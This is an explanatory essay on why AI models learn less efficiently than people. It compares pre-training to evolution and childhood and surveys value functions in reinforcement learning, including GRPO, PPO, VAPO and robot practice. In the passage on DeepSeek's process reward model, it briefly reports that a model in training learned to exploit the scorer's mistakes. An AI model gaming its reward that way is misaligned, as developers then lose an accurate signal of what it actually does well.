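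Buying training data from experts avoids several of the obstacles to learning after deployment. The experts have agreed to the sale, one set of weights serves every customer, and the company pays for a skill once instead of having each copy learn it. This works well for bioinformatics, where the same methods are useful in many laboratories. It wouldn't help a dispatcher who needs a model to know one firm's loading bays, because no data company would find that information worth recording, and it would soon be out of date.

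Ho himself points out that most work is hard to turn into a graded exercise. Watching an expert do a job well doesn't show whether other choices would have turned out better or worse. A model that learns in use has the same problem, but it can try alternatives. Cursor can give different versions of Composer to different users and compare the results, though this works only for situations that come up thousands of times. Sutskever told Patel there is also a risk that researchers inadvertently choose training exercises that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on. Buying data one field at a time could then raise test scores without producing the general ability to learn that he thinks is missing.

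### The companies' bets

SSI has staked the most on learning after deployment, since Sutskever plans to release a system that is eager to learn rather than one that is already an expert. When Patel asked how a company that had then raised $3 billion could compete, Sutskever replied that rivals spent most of their larger budgets on serving customers and supporting many separate projects. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever thought SSI had enough computing power to prove its idea, but the company has not published results that would let others judge.

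Silver has founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue reinforcement learning from experience. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is developing a different kind of model at his start-up AMI Labs. He wants it to learn how the world works by observation and to predict the consequences of an action before taking it, according to the publication Transformer. That could reduce the trial and error a learner needs, but so far the method has worked only for fairly short, specific tasks, such as a robot moving objects it had not seen before.

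The large laboratories are mostly adding to their existing approach. Altman still expects language models to improve with scale, while Amodei thinks continual learning may be easier than it looks. According to Transformer, Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for very large models that simulate the world. It has also continued to improve pre-training for Gemini. These companies lead in finished products, but their products don't show whether a smaller model that kept learning could have done the same work at lower cost.

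## Is pre-training more like evolution or like childhood?

Children learn to talk from far fewer words than language models do. If pre-training is like childhood, models learn extremely inefficiently and probably lack a learning method that people have. If it is more like the evolution of the human brain, the enormous amount of text is needed only once, to produce a learner, and a fair comparison with a person starts only when the finished model is given a new task.

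### Four positions

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, leans towards evolution. In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, he called pre-training "crappy evolution", a practical way to get a network to a useful starting point when nobody knows how to run the real process. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned how, so evolution must have built the ability in. Developers instead train networks to imitate internet text, which produces what Karpathy calls a ghost, a different kind of intelligence from an animal's.

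Karpathy thinks pre-training both fills the network with knowledge and produces general procedures, such as noticing a pattern in the context and continuing it. He suspects that models rely too much on the knowledge and do badly when a task differs from anything online, so he wants researchers to remove some of it and keep a "cognitive core". Patel objected that evolution doesn't supply knowledge as pre-training does. DNA can't hold the strength of every connection in a brain, so evolution seems closer to finding a method for learning during life. Karpathy agreed that DNA must compress the brain's design drastically and that it encodes learning algorithms. He also guessed that people use reinforcement learning mostly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thezvi disagrees, because he finds he predicts people, including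 himself, better when he assumes they also use it for intellectual tasks.

Sutton thinks no animal learns as a language model does. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton*, recorded a month earlier, that training text shows a model what a person did in some situation and implies that it should do the same. An infant gets no such examples. It waves its hands, moves its eyes and makes noises, and learns from what happens next. Sutton accepts that animals learn to predict events, but he doesn't count next-token prediction as that kind of learning. He sees the next token as what the model ought to say, and he thinks predicting it teaches the model nothing about how the world will respond.

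Patel replied that children try to copy their mothers' sounds and later go to school. He also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to begin by imitating its elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich, but considered imitation a small addition to the trial and error and prediction that people share with squirrels. They disagreed partly because Sutton wants to understand animals first, while Patel wants to know what got people to the Moon. Imitation must matter a good deal for a system that is supposed to learn a job from its colleagues. Sequoia Capital's page on Oak Lab gives a milder version of Sutton's view, in which language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

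The developmental evidence partly supports both views. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) points out that infants' first vocal experiments don't resemble the speech around them, and that children with hearing loss make them too. Children also don't start by copying how adults walk, but roll and crawl first. Children and several other species do imitate, though, and to do so they must translate what they saw into movements of their own, differently shaped bodies. A language model doesn't need to do this translation, because the text it observes is already in the same form as its output.

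In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei places pre-training between evolution and lifetime learning, because a language model starts with random weights, while a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. He places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He finds it puzzling that models need trillions of words, but guesses that this won't matter, since a trained model adapts well to material in a long context. When Patel repeated his objection about the practice environments that companies buy, Amodei answered that the aim is broad generalisation, not coverage of every skill. He had seen generalisation improve between GPT-1, which learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, and GPT-2, which learned from a wide sample of the web.

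Sutskever told Patel that pre-training is meant to fill the roles of both evolution and childhood, but that he doesn't think it has a human analogue. A 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's training data and has much less knowledge, yet somehow understands it more deeply and wouldn't make the model's mistakes. Amodei describes almost the same facts but expects more and broader training to close the gap, while Sutskever takes the gap as a sign that a principle of learning is missing. Which of them is closer to the truth depends on how much people inherit and how much they take in as children.

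### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold at most

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.78 gigabytes.

The human brain has some 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Because there are about 86 billion neurons, identifying the one at the other end of each synapse takes about 36 bits. The full list would take up 450 terabytes, nearly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Even one bit per synapse, to mark it as strong or weak, would take 16,000 times the genome's capacity. Genes therefore can't list the brain's wiring and can only hold rules for growing it.

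The genome of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* could hold a complete list of the connections between its 302 neurons. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a table of every possible connection takes about 90,000 bits, while the genome holds up to 200 million.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and one of Shuvaev's co-authors, calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), he argues that most animal behaviour doesn't come from clever learning. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

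Zador explains why evolution would favour innate ability. Suppose one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, and a rival starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If both end up equally capable, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month. Learning is useful when conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows. Often an animal inherits a general structure and fills in the details from experience. Rat pups, for example, form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, but the contents of the map depend on the place.

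Zador also suspects that the bottleneck is useful. A genome too small to record details has to make do with compact rules, and compact rules may apply more widely, much as limiting a network's size can keep it from overfitting. Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with two artificial networks. The small one stands for the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them, and by doing this for every pair it generates all the weights of a large network, which performs the actual task. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to its weights, regenerated the large one from the small one, and repeated the cycle. They were looking for a low value of

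J = E₀ + γH

where E₀ is the error of the large network before it has had any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how much size counts. In practice they chose a size and then reduced the error as far as they could.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
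| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights scores 10 per cent on either task, so a small genome can clearly encode a skill. But the inborn skill didn't make networks learn faster. On the photographs, networks that had it improved at the same rate as networks with random weights, only from a higher starting point. A network with an inborn ability to read digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.

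Transfer worked better from the photographs, which are more varied. A network learned to read house numbers faster when Shuvaev and colleagues passed on the first one or two layers in compressed form than when they copied those layers uncompressed. Passing on the last two layers made it learn worse. The bottleneck can therefore favour general features, as Zador hoped, but only in some layers and with a rich enough task. The experiment couldn't show whether evolution finds better ways of learning, because the learning procedure stayed the same. The compression was also far milder than the 16,000-fold or more that a human brain would need.

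### How learning can guide evolution

Evolution and learning also affect each other, which complicates any attempt to match pre-training to one of them. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated an effect that the psychologist James Mark Baldwin had proposed in 1896. Each of their 1,000 simulated animals had a brain with 20 possible connections. Only one of the roughly one million (2²⁰) settings was useful, and a brain with 19 connections right did no better than a brain with none. Evolution alone could find that setting only by luck, and mating would then break it up.

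In the simulation, a gene could fix its connection as present, fix it as absent, or leave it open to learning. At the start, a quarter of the genes were of the first kind, a quarter of the second and half of the third. During its life, each animal made up to 1,000 random guesses at its open connections and stopped if it hit the right setting. Its chance of being chosen as a parent was proportional to

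1 + 19n/1,000

where n is the number of guesses it had left. An animal born with the right setting was thus 20 times as likely to reproduce as one that never found it.

About three animals in a thousand had no wrong connections at the start, since (3/4)²⁰ is 0.003. These could find the answer by guessing, and those with more correct genes found it sooner. By the formula, an animal with ten open connections and the rest correct scores about 8 on average, one with five open scores about 19.4, and one with none open scores 20. Learning therefore lets evolution favor animals that are partly correct, instead of only those with every connection correct. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the wrong genes soon disappeared and the correct ones spread, although no animal passed on anything it had learned. Many connections stayed open, because an animal that can quickly guess the last few gains almost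 nothing from inheriting them.

Evolution in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation rewards animals for learning quickly, whereas pre-training rewards a network for predicting text. In-context learning emerged from pre-training because it helps prediction, but nobody selected the weights for how well they would take further updates. Tandon and colleagues' test-time training is closer to the simulation, since they adjusted the starting weights to make later updates more useful. The difference in what is rewarded also weakens the idea that the cost of pre-training is simply the cost of producing a learner, because much of it may go toward knowledge that a better learner could pick up later.

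### What a child hears and sees

A child has heard roughly 100 million words by age 13, and many have heard fewer. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many. Newer models were probably trained on more.

LeCun has replied that the comparison should count bytes of visual input instead of words. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. That comes to around 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models at the time. In later talks he has used about two megabytes a second, which makes the two amounts similar. On either figure, a child does not seem short of data. But a byte of video usually contains much less new information than a byte of text, because consecutive moments look almost the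 same. Sutskever made a related point to Patel when he recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, even though a child that age spends most of its time at home and sees little variety.

LeCun's reply also has difficulty accounting for blind children. In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described children blind from birth who learned to speak much as sighted children do. One even gave the word "look" a sensible meaning. When asked to look up, she raised her hands, while sighted children wearing blindfolds raised their heads. So a large stream of visual data can't be necessary for learning language from few words. But blind children still touch things, act, and talk with people who respond to them, so their example doesn't show that words alone would be enough.

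A 2024 study in *Science* by Wai Keen Vong and colleagues measured what a network can learn from a child's surroundings. A boy had worn a head camera for some hours each week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the video, about 1 per cent of his waking life, to train a network to match frames with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On cleaner pictures of objects it hadn't seen, it was right only about 35 per cent of the time.

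So a network with no inborn knowledge of language can learn the meanings of some everyday nouns from a small part of one childhood. Transcripts made its task easier than the boy's by already dividing speech into words, but the task was also harder because the network couldn't pick up a ball or ask about it. The study provides little evidence about grammar, where claims of innate knowledge are strongest.

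### Language models trained on a child's ration of words

Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that the sentences a child hears are consistent with an endless number of grammars, so children must inherit constraints that lead them to the right one. The BabyLM challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, is relevant to this argument. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as sample-efficient pre-training on "developmentally plausible corpora". Entrants may use 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another.

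The most common test, called BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon found in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) that the best entry scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score around 90 per cent, and a group's majority answer scores 96 per cent.

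Scores are much lower for constructions that children rarely hear. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words got 65 per cent on a benchmark of these, and it barely beat chance at forming questions. To turn "The boy who is sleeping can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can", the auxiliary verb in the main clause. A learner who went by word order would move the first auxiliary, "is", and say "Is the boy who sleeping can swim?" Small networks trained on transcripts of conversations with children failed to follow the structural rule, and increasing the training data from 10 to 50 million words didn't help GPT-2. Bazin and colleagues cite studies in which children reach adult-like grammar by the age of five, after about 50 million words.

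The contest gives the models some advantages over children. They can train on their text up to ten times, so a model in the larger track can process a billion words, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Only about a tenth of the training text for the entry that scored best on BLiMP was speech to children, and a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model. But the models get no sights, sounds or conversation.

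Bazin and colleagues noticed that the kind of text made no consistent difference. In one study, GPT-2 models scored the same after training on 4.3 million words of family conversation as after training on the same amount of Wikipedia, but in another, a child-like corpus worked better. They conclude that networks and infants learn differently, since a good model of a child should be sensitive to a child's surroundings. The evidence for that is thin, because children may not depend much on speech directed at them either. Among the Tsimane, a farming and foraging people in Bolivia, adults rarely talk directly to small children, but the children still learn the language.

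On ordinary grammar, a model trained on about as many words as a child hears is only a few points behind people, so most of the trillions of extra words behind the ratio of 110,000 must go towards other things, such as facts, foreign languages and specialist skills that no 13-year-old has. On question formation, more text of the same kind didn't help within the range tested, so children's advantage there seems to come from something other than the quantity of words. Bazin and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the advantage is an innate grammar. It only means that nobody can yet cite small language models as proof that children manage without one.

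### Learning by watching, acting and switching between them

Children's brains also change how they learn as they grow. At six months, infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they can do this only with human faces. Between 6 and 12 months they get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at those of others. Dupoux and colleagues compare critical periods, when one part of the brain is unusually plastic, to a learning-rate schedule. Newborns are short-sighted and move their muscles in groups, which simplifies what they have to learn first.

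Pre-training has such a schedule too, but it covers the whole network at once, whereas different abilities in a brain have different schedules, and adults go on learning. The loss of plasticity that Dohare and Hernandez-Garcia measured in networks is an unplanned side effect. BabyLM entrants have tried to copy the simple start by putting easier sentences first. Bazin and colleagues report that hand-chosen orders didn't help consistently, while orders based on the model's own predictions made a substantial difference.

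Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose an architecture that would let a machine manage such things itself. System A learns by observation, as a language model does in pre-training, and builds a model of what tends to happen. System B learns by acting and finding out what works. A robot with only System B would need far too many attempts, but System A can predict the results of an action before the robot tries it. System A can't choose its own data and often can't tell a cause from a coincidence, but System B can turn the camera, or push an object to see whether it falls.

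System M, the controller, controls which of them learns from what, and when. It monitors summary signals such as prediction errors, uncertainty and energy levels, but doesn't process images or movements itself. It also connects or disconnects the other parts, including a store of past episodes for replay. If System A's predictions about a toy kept failing, for example, System M could have System B play with the toy and send the results to System A. Engineers do this job for current models when they select the data and decide when to switch from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

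The proposal separates the two processes that pre-training runs together. An artificial genome, φ, specifies the starting state of all three systems, and then a lifetime of learning begins:

A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

A and B change with experience, while M stays fixed from birth. An outer loop acts as evolution, running many such lives and adjusting φ to improve the results. The designers write only the environments and the measure of success.

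The outer loop gets only one data point from an entire life, and Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions. If each life involved only the 100 million words of a childhood, a million lives would take 10¹⁴ words, about nine times Llama 3's training text. The learners could be much smaller than Llama 3 and the experience could come from a simulator, but replacing pre-training with this method may still end up more expensive. Dupoux and colleagues report no experiments, call their design a tentative blueprint, and think fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away. A fixed System M is also a strong assumption, since people learn new ways of learning at school. They acknowledge this and argue that a fixed System M could still support learning from instruction.

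### Skills too recent to have evolved

Sutskever argues that human learning is efficient for some reason other than inheritance. He conceded to Patel that evolution has probably given people a great deal for vision, hearing and movement, which their ancestors needed for many millions of years. That may explain why robots can't yet learn a new physical skill in the real world as fast as a person. But people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which their ancestors didn't need. So, he reasons, people may "just have better machine learning, period". When Patel remarked that models already outdo the average person at mathematics and coding, Sutskever replied that models are still worse at learning them.

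Evolution has not had time to produce a talent for programming or written mathematics, since electronic computers have existed for about three generations and written mathematics for perhaps 200. But programming may draw on abilities that did evolve. In 2007 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed this for reading and arithmetic, and called it "neuronal recycling". Readers of very different scripts use nearly the same patch of visual cortex, which suggests that reading takes over circuits that evolved to recognise objects. A programmer could likewise draw on inherited abilities to keep track of objects, follow sequences of actions and use language.

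Zador's view of human evolution fits this reply. Modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and he sees no evidence that their brains use any principle a mouse's brain lacks. He infers that language and reasoning may have been fairly easy to add once the older foundation existed. If so, how recently a skill appeared is a poor guide to how much evolution had already contributed to it.

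People also invented mathematics and programming. A notation or programming language that nobody could learn would not have survived, so these skills suit human brains partly because people selected them. Even so, people don't learn them especially fast. Twelve years of school with 180 one-hour lessons a year comes to over 2,000 hours of mathematics, and many pupils still struggle with fractions. Nearly all of those pupils learned to speak without lessons. If people owed their success mainly to a better general learning method, this gap between mathematics and speech would be hard to explain.

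Sutskever's argument still has some force. At 10,000 words an hour, those lessons would contain about 20 million words, around two millionths of Llama 3's training text. If people can learn from so little because they reuse old abilities, we still need to explain how those abilities combine so well for a purpose they never served before. Sutskever says models lack this kind of generalisation. Reuse would therefore change the source of the human advantage without removing it. Sutskever also raised the possibility that human neurons do more computation than researchers think, which would make the advantage harder to copy.

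Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing how many attempts people and machines need to learn a new video game. Rachit Dubey and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had tried something similar in 2018 in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They redrew a simple game so that ladders, keys and enemies were unrecognizable, and changed other things that players take for granted, but kept the underlying problem the same. People needed about two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the altered version. Much of their speed on the original therefore came from what they already knew about the world, which supports the reply to Sutskever. But the players were adults, with both an evolved brain and a childhood behind them, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

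## What does a value function add to reinforcement learning?

People may also need fewer attempts than machines because they can judge an attempt before it is over. When Patel asked how a teenager learning to drive improves without an outside teacher, Sutskever replied that the teenager has a value function and senses at once how badly the driving is going. Developers usually train language models without a value function, grading only the finished answer.

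### The temporal-difference error

In the earlier chess example, the only reward came at the end of the game. When rewards can come at any step, the value of a situation, or state, s, is

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards after each of the following steps. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away keeps only about 0.00004 of its size, so developers of language models commonly set γ to 1.

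After one step, the learner has received a reward r and reached a new state, s′. The temporal-difference error compares what it now expects with what it expected before:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

When the chess player loses her rook, the value of her position falls from 0.6 to 0.15. She has received no reward yet, so with γ = 1 the error is 0 + 0.15 − 0.6 = −0.45. A learning program uses this error to correct its estimate of V(s) and to make the bad move less likely.

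Sutskever's example of the hopeless proof works the same way, but over a longer stretch. Suppose a solver decides to try induction when V is 0.40, and V stays there for a thousand steps. Then it discovers that induction can't work. V falls to 0.10, because little time remains to try anything else, and the error at that step is −0.30. But the mistake was the decision to try induction, a thousand steps earlier. Finding the actions responsible for a reward is known as credit assignment, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) surveys for language models. A common method adds up the errors that follow an action:

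A(t) = δ(t) + γλδ(t+1) + (γλ)²δ(t+2) + …

A(t) is the advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse the action at step t was than expected, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the full error of −0.30 reaches the decision to try induction, and training can discourage that decision before anyone grades the solution. With λ = 0.95, a common default, the fraction of the error that reaches the decision is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

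### One grade for every token

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a widely used method without a learned value function, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same question several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and each earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that every token in an attempt receives the same advantage.

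If the solver wastes a thousand steps on induction, then tries something else and succeeds, GRPO rewards each wasted step with +1.73. A value function would assign −0.30 to the dead end and +0.90 to the recovery. GRPO can still learn to avoid dead ends, because they turn up more often in failures than in successes, but it needs many attempts.

A pass-or-fail grade also contains little information. If a model succeeds with probability p, the grade of one attempt provides at most

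H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

| Success rate | Most information per grade | Groups of eight with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 99% |
| 25% | 0.81 bits | 90% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 8% |

The last column matters because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same grade. At a success rate of 1 per cent, this is true of 92 per cent of groups. The four words "The kettle is hot" took 13.3 bits to encode, whereas the grade for an attempt of tens of thousands of tokens provides at most one bit. This comparison somewhat overstates pre-training's advantage, since much of the information in a text is useless for any particular task, while a grade concerns exactly what the developer wants.

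A value function can store information from earlier grades and apply it to new problems, though it can't increase the information in a grade. For example, if solutions that divide by zero have usually failed, the value function can assign a low value to the next step that divides by zero, even in an attempt that succeeds.

### Why laboratories dropped value functions

The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate value, usually about as large as the language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory by omitting this network, which leaves two model copies instead of three, since training also keeps a reference copy of the original model. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, the weights then take up 280 gigabytes instead of 420. The book adds that researchers had not established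 a good way to train a value function from a language model.

DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that predicting the final reward from a partial answer is inherently difficult, and becomes harder as models learn to reason at length, because a model may correct an early error later. When DeepSeek compared the methods on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO with λ at 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO, and PPO with λ at 1 did almost as well. The value function therefore added computation and a setting that needed careful tuning, without improving the result.

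*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek had also tried two other ways of giving feedback within an answer. One was a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. The researchers struggled to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores several continuations from each point and uses a value model to choose among them. Text offers exponentially more continuations than chess, and when the researchers capped the number, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, so the search couldn't keep improving the language model.

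Only the second failure counts directly against value functions. A process reward changes the model's training objective, so if the scorer gives higher scores to confident phrasing, the model will learn to produce it. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bringing Value Models Back* that a value function used as a baseline doesn't change the objective. If the advantage is the final reward minus V(s) and V(s) is 0.2 too high, the advantage of every possible next token falls by 0.2 and their order stays the same.

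That protection depends on waiting for the final reward. Sutskever's solver learns earlier by using V(s′), the estimated value of the new state, so an error in that estimate makes the update wrong too. The more a method relies on the value function for early feedback, the more the function's errors affect learning. The parameter λ sets this tradeoff, which helps explain why DeepSeek found PPO so sensitive to λ.

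When Patel raised DeepSeek's objection, Sutskever called it a "lack of faith in deep learning". He granted that the mapping might be difficult to learn but fully expected value functions to be used in the future, if they weren't already.

### The evidence for bringing them back

ByteDance researchers had already published a counterexample, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), in April 2025. *VAPO* traced much of PPO's failure to two causes. First, developers often started the value network from a reward model, which had learned to score finished answers and gave misleading estimates for unfinished ones. Second, with λ = 0.95, the final reward had almost no effect on tokens more than 100 before the end of an answer, so the value network was learning mainly from its own biased estimates.

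VAPO first trains the value network on the actual results of a frozen language model. It then uses λ = 1 to train the value network and a separate λ for the language model, which depends on the length of the answer, l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

For an answer of 10,000 tokens this gives 0.998. The weights in the advantage formula then add up to 500 instead of 20, so credit reaches much further back. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and all the methods start from the same base model with 32 billion weights:

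| Method | Learned value function | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified PPO | Yes | 5 |
| DeepSeek's GRPO | No | 47 |
| DAPO, a later method of the same type | No | 50 |
| VAPO | Yes | 60 |
| VAPO, value network not trained first | Yes | 11 |
| VAPO, one λ for both networks | Yes | 33 |
| VAPO, λ not adjusted for length | Yes | 45 |
| VAPO, no extra imitation of correct answers | Yes | 54 |

VAPO matched DAPO's score with 60 per cent as many training steps, and three repeated runs all peaked at scores of 60 to 61. Besides using a value function, VAPO trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, which DAPO doesn't do. Without this imitation, VAPO's ten-point lead shrinks to four points. The results for the value network mainly show how easily a poorly trained one can ruin a run. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) raises theoretical doubts about whether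 value estimates stay accurate in long reasoning and on unfamiliar problems.

Shan and colleagues trained value networks with 0.6 to 14 billion weights to predict how often a fixed model would succeed from a given point in an answer. The larger networks were barely more accurate, and results varied sharply with the random starting point of training. A network that outputs a number in one pass does a fixed amount of sequential calculation, and theory suggests that some value functions need more.

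The alternative, GenAC, is a language model that reasons in writing about the partial solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10. It also receives the size and recent success rate of the model it is evaluating, because the value of a partial solution depends on which model has to finish it. Even GPT-5 was poor at this without training for the task, with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a trained model with 8 billion weights. In one example, GenAC's estimate fell from 0.6 to 0.1 when the model being trained wrongly rejected a valid solution.

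These better estimates brought modest gains. A model trained with GenAC averaged 51.9 per cent across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4 per cent with a conventional value network and 50.2 per cent with GRPO. Each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computing power as a round of PPO. GenAC's estimates are also still far from reliable. It picked the best of eight possible next passages 33 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the conventional network and 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

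Other work from 2026 tries to assign credit more finely with less computation or by simpler means. *VIMPO* (2026) derives a value for each token from the language model itself, without a second network. *Le Critique* (2026) gives the value function a reference solution that is hidden from the model being trained, so it can detect sooner when an attempt has gone wrong. That could make training on exercises more efficient, but a new employee's tasks rarely come with a reference solution.

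### Robots that learn from practice

Value functions have had a more practical test in robotics. *π*0.6* (November 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot struggling to insert a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine. It may be struggling because it picked up the portafilter at the wrong angle earlier. A person demonstrating the task wouldn't make this mistake, so a robot trained only to imitate demonstrations has never seen how to recover from it.

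The technical paper *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called Recap. One network turns camera images and instructions into arm movements, and a smaller one, with 670 million weights, estimates value. The robot receives a reward of −1 for every step, 0 when an attempt ends in success, and a large penalty when it ends in failure. For attempts that succeed, the value is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. The value network divides the range of possible values into 201 intervals and gives each a probability, and the program uses these probabilities to calculate an average.

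Suppose the network expects 600 more steps, and 50 steps later expects 500. The advantage is

−50 + (−500) − (−600) = +50

so the robot has saved 50 steps, or one second, compared with what the network expected. If the estimate had stayed at 600, the advantage would be −50. The training program labels each action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether it exceeds a threshold for that task, and trains the robot on all of them. In use, the robot always gets the positive label as part of its input. It can thus learn from bad attempts without copying them.

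Practice more than doubled the robot's successful tasks per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved its failures. Success rates exceeded 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break, according to the paper, but for 18 hours, from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., according to the company's web page.

The robots improved with little practice. Their output when folding T-shirts and shorts rose by 50 per cent after two rounds of 300 attempts, spread over four robots and without human corrections. If every attempt had used the full 200 seconds allowed, one round would have taken about four hours. In another test, after two rounds of 600 attempts, a robot folded a shirt with its collar facing up 97 per cent of the time. Assembling boxes required more help, and each round included 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections.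 Output fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second.

The experiment is better evidence for learning from practice than for the value function. Amin and colleagues found that their way of using the value estimates worked better than two others, but the main comparisons don't include robots that had the same practice without a value function. People also judged whether each attempt had succeeded and reset the scene afterwards. Like the engineers behind Cursor's coding models, the researchers updated the system in batches rather than continuously. After each round, they went back to the pre-trained networks and retrained them on all the data for the task, because this avoided drift.

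### Is a value function only faster?

Sutskever told Patel that anything one can do with a value function, "you can do without, just more slowly", and that poor generalisation is the more fundamental problem. For language models trained on exercises, the evidence mostly supports him. GRPO and DAPO reached good results without a value function, and GenAC beat GRPO by less than two points. VAPO's higher final score might reflect a higher ceiling, as Yue and colleagues believe, but nobody has shown that DAPO couldn't match it with more training or the extra imitation that VAPO used.

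A developer can estimate the value of a half-finished answer without a value network by having the model finish it many times and measuring how often it succeeds. Twenty-five continuations give an estimate with a standard error of at most 0.1. Doing this at ten points in an answer requires 250 continuations, which is slow and takes a lot of compute. Shan and colleagues used such estimates to check their own value networks.

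This substitute works because a computer can return to the same point in a proof. A robot can't return to the moment before it dropped a cup, and a dispatcher can't replay an argument with a customer 25 times. GRPO also requires several attempts at the same question, and many situations at work occur only once. Outside a simulator, using repeated attempts in place of a value function may therefore be impossible as well as slow.

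Slow learning is also a bigger problem in the real world. If a job takes three hours and a beginner succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the first success will take 300 hours on average. A thousand simulated copies can put in those hours in 18 minutes, but a single worker needs more than seven 40-hour weeks. The hundred grades from those attempts contain at most 8 bits of information. Real failures also break things and annoy customers. A learner driver who feels the car drifting towards the kerb can correct it and remember the lesson, but one who learned only from final outcomes would have to hit something first.

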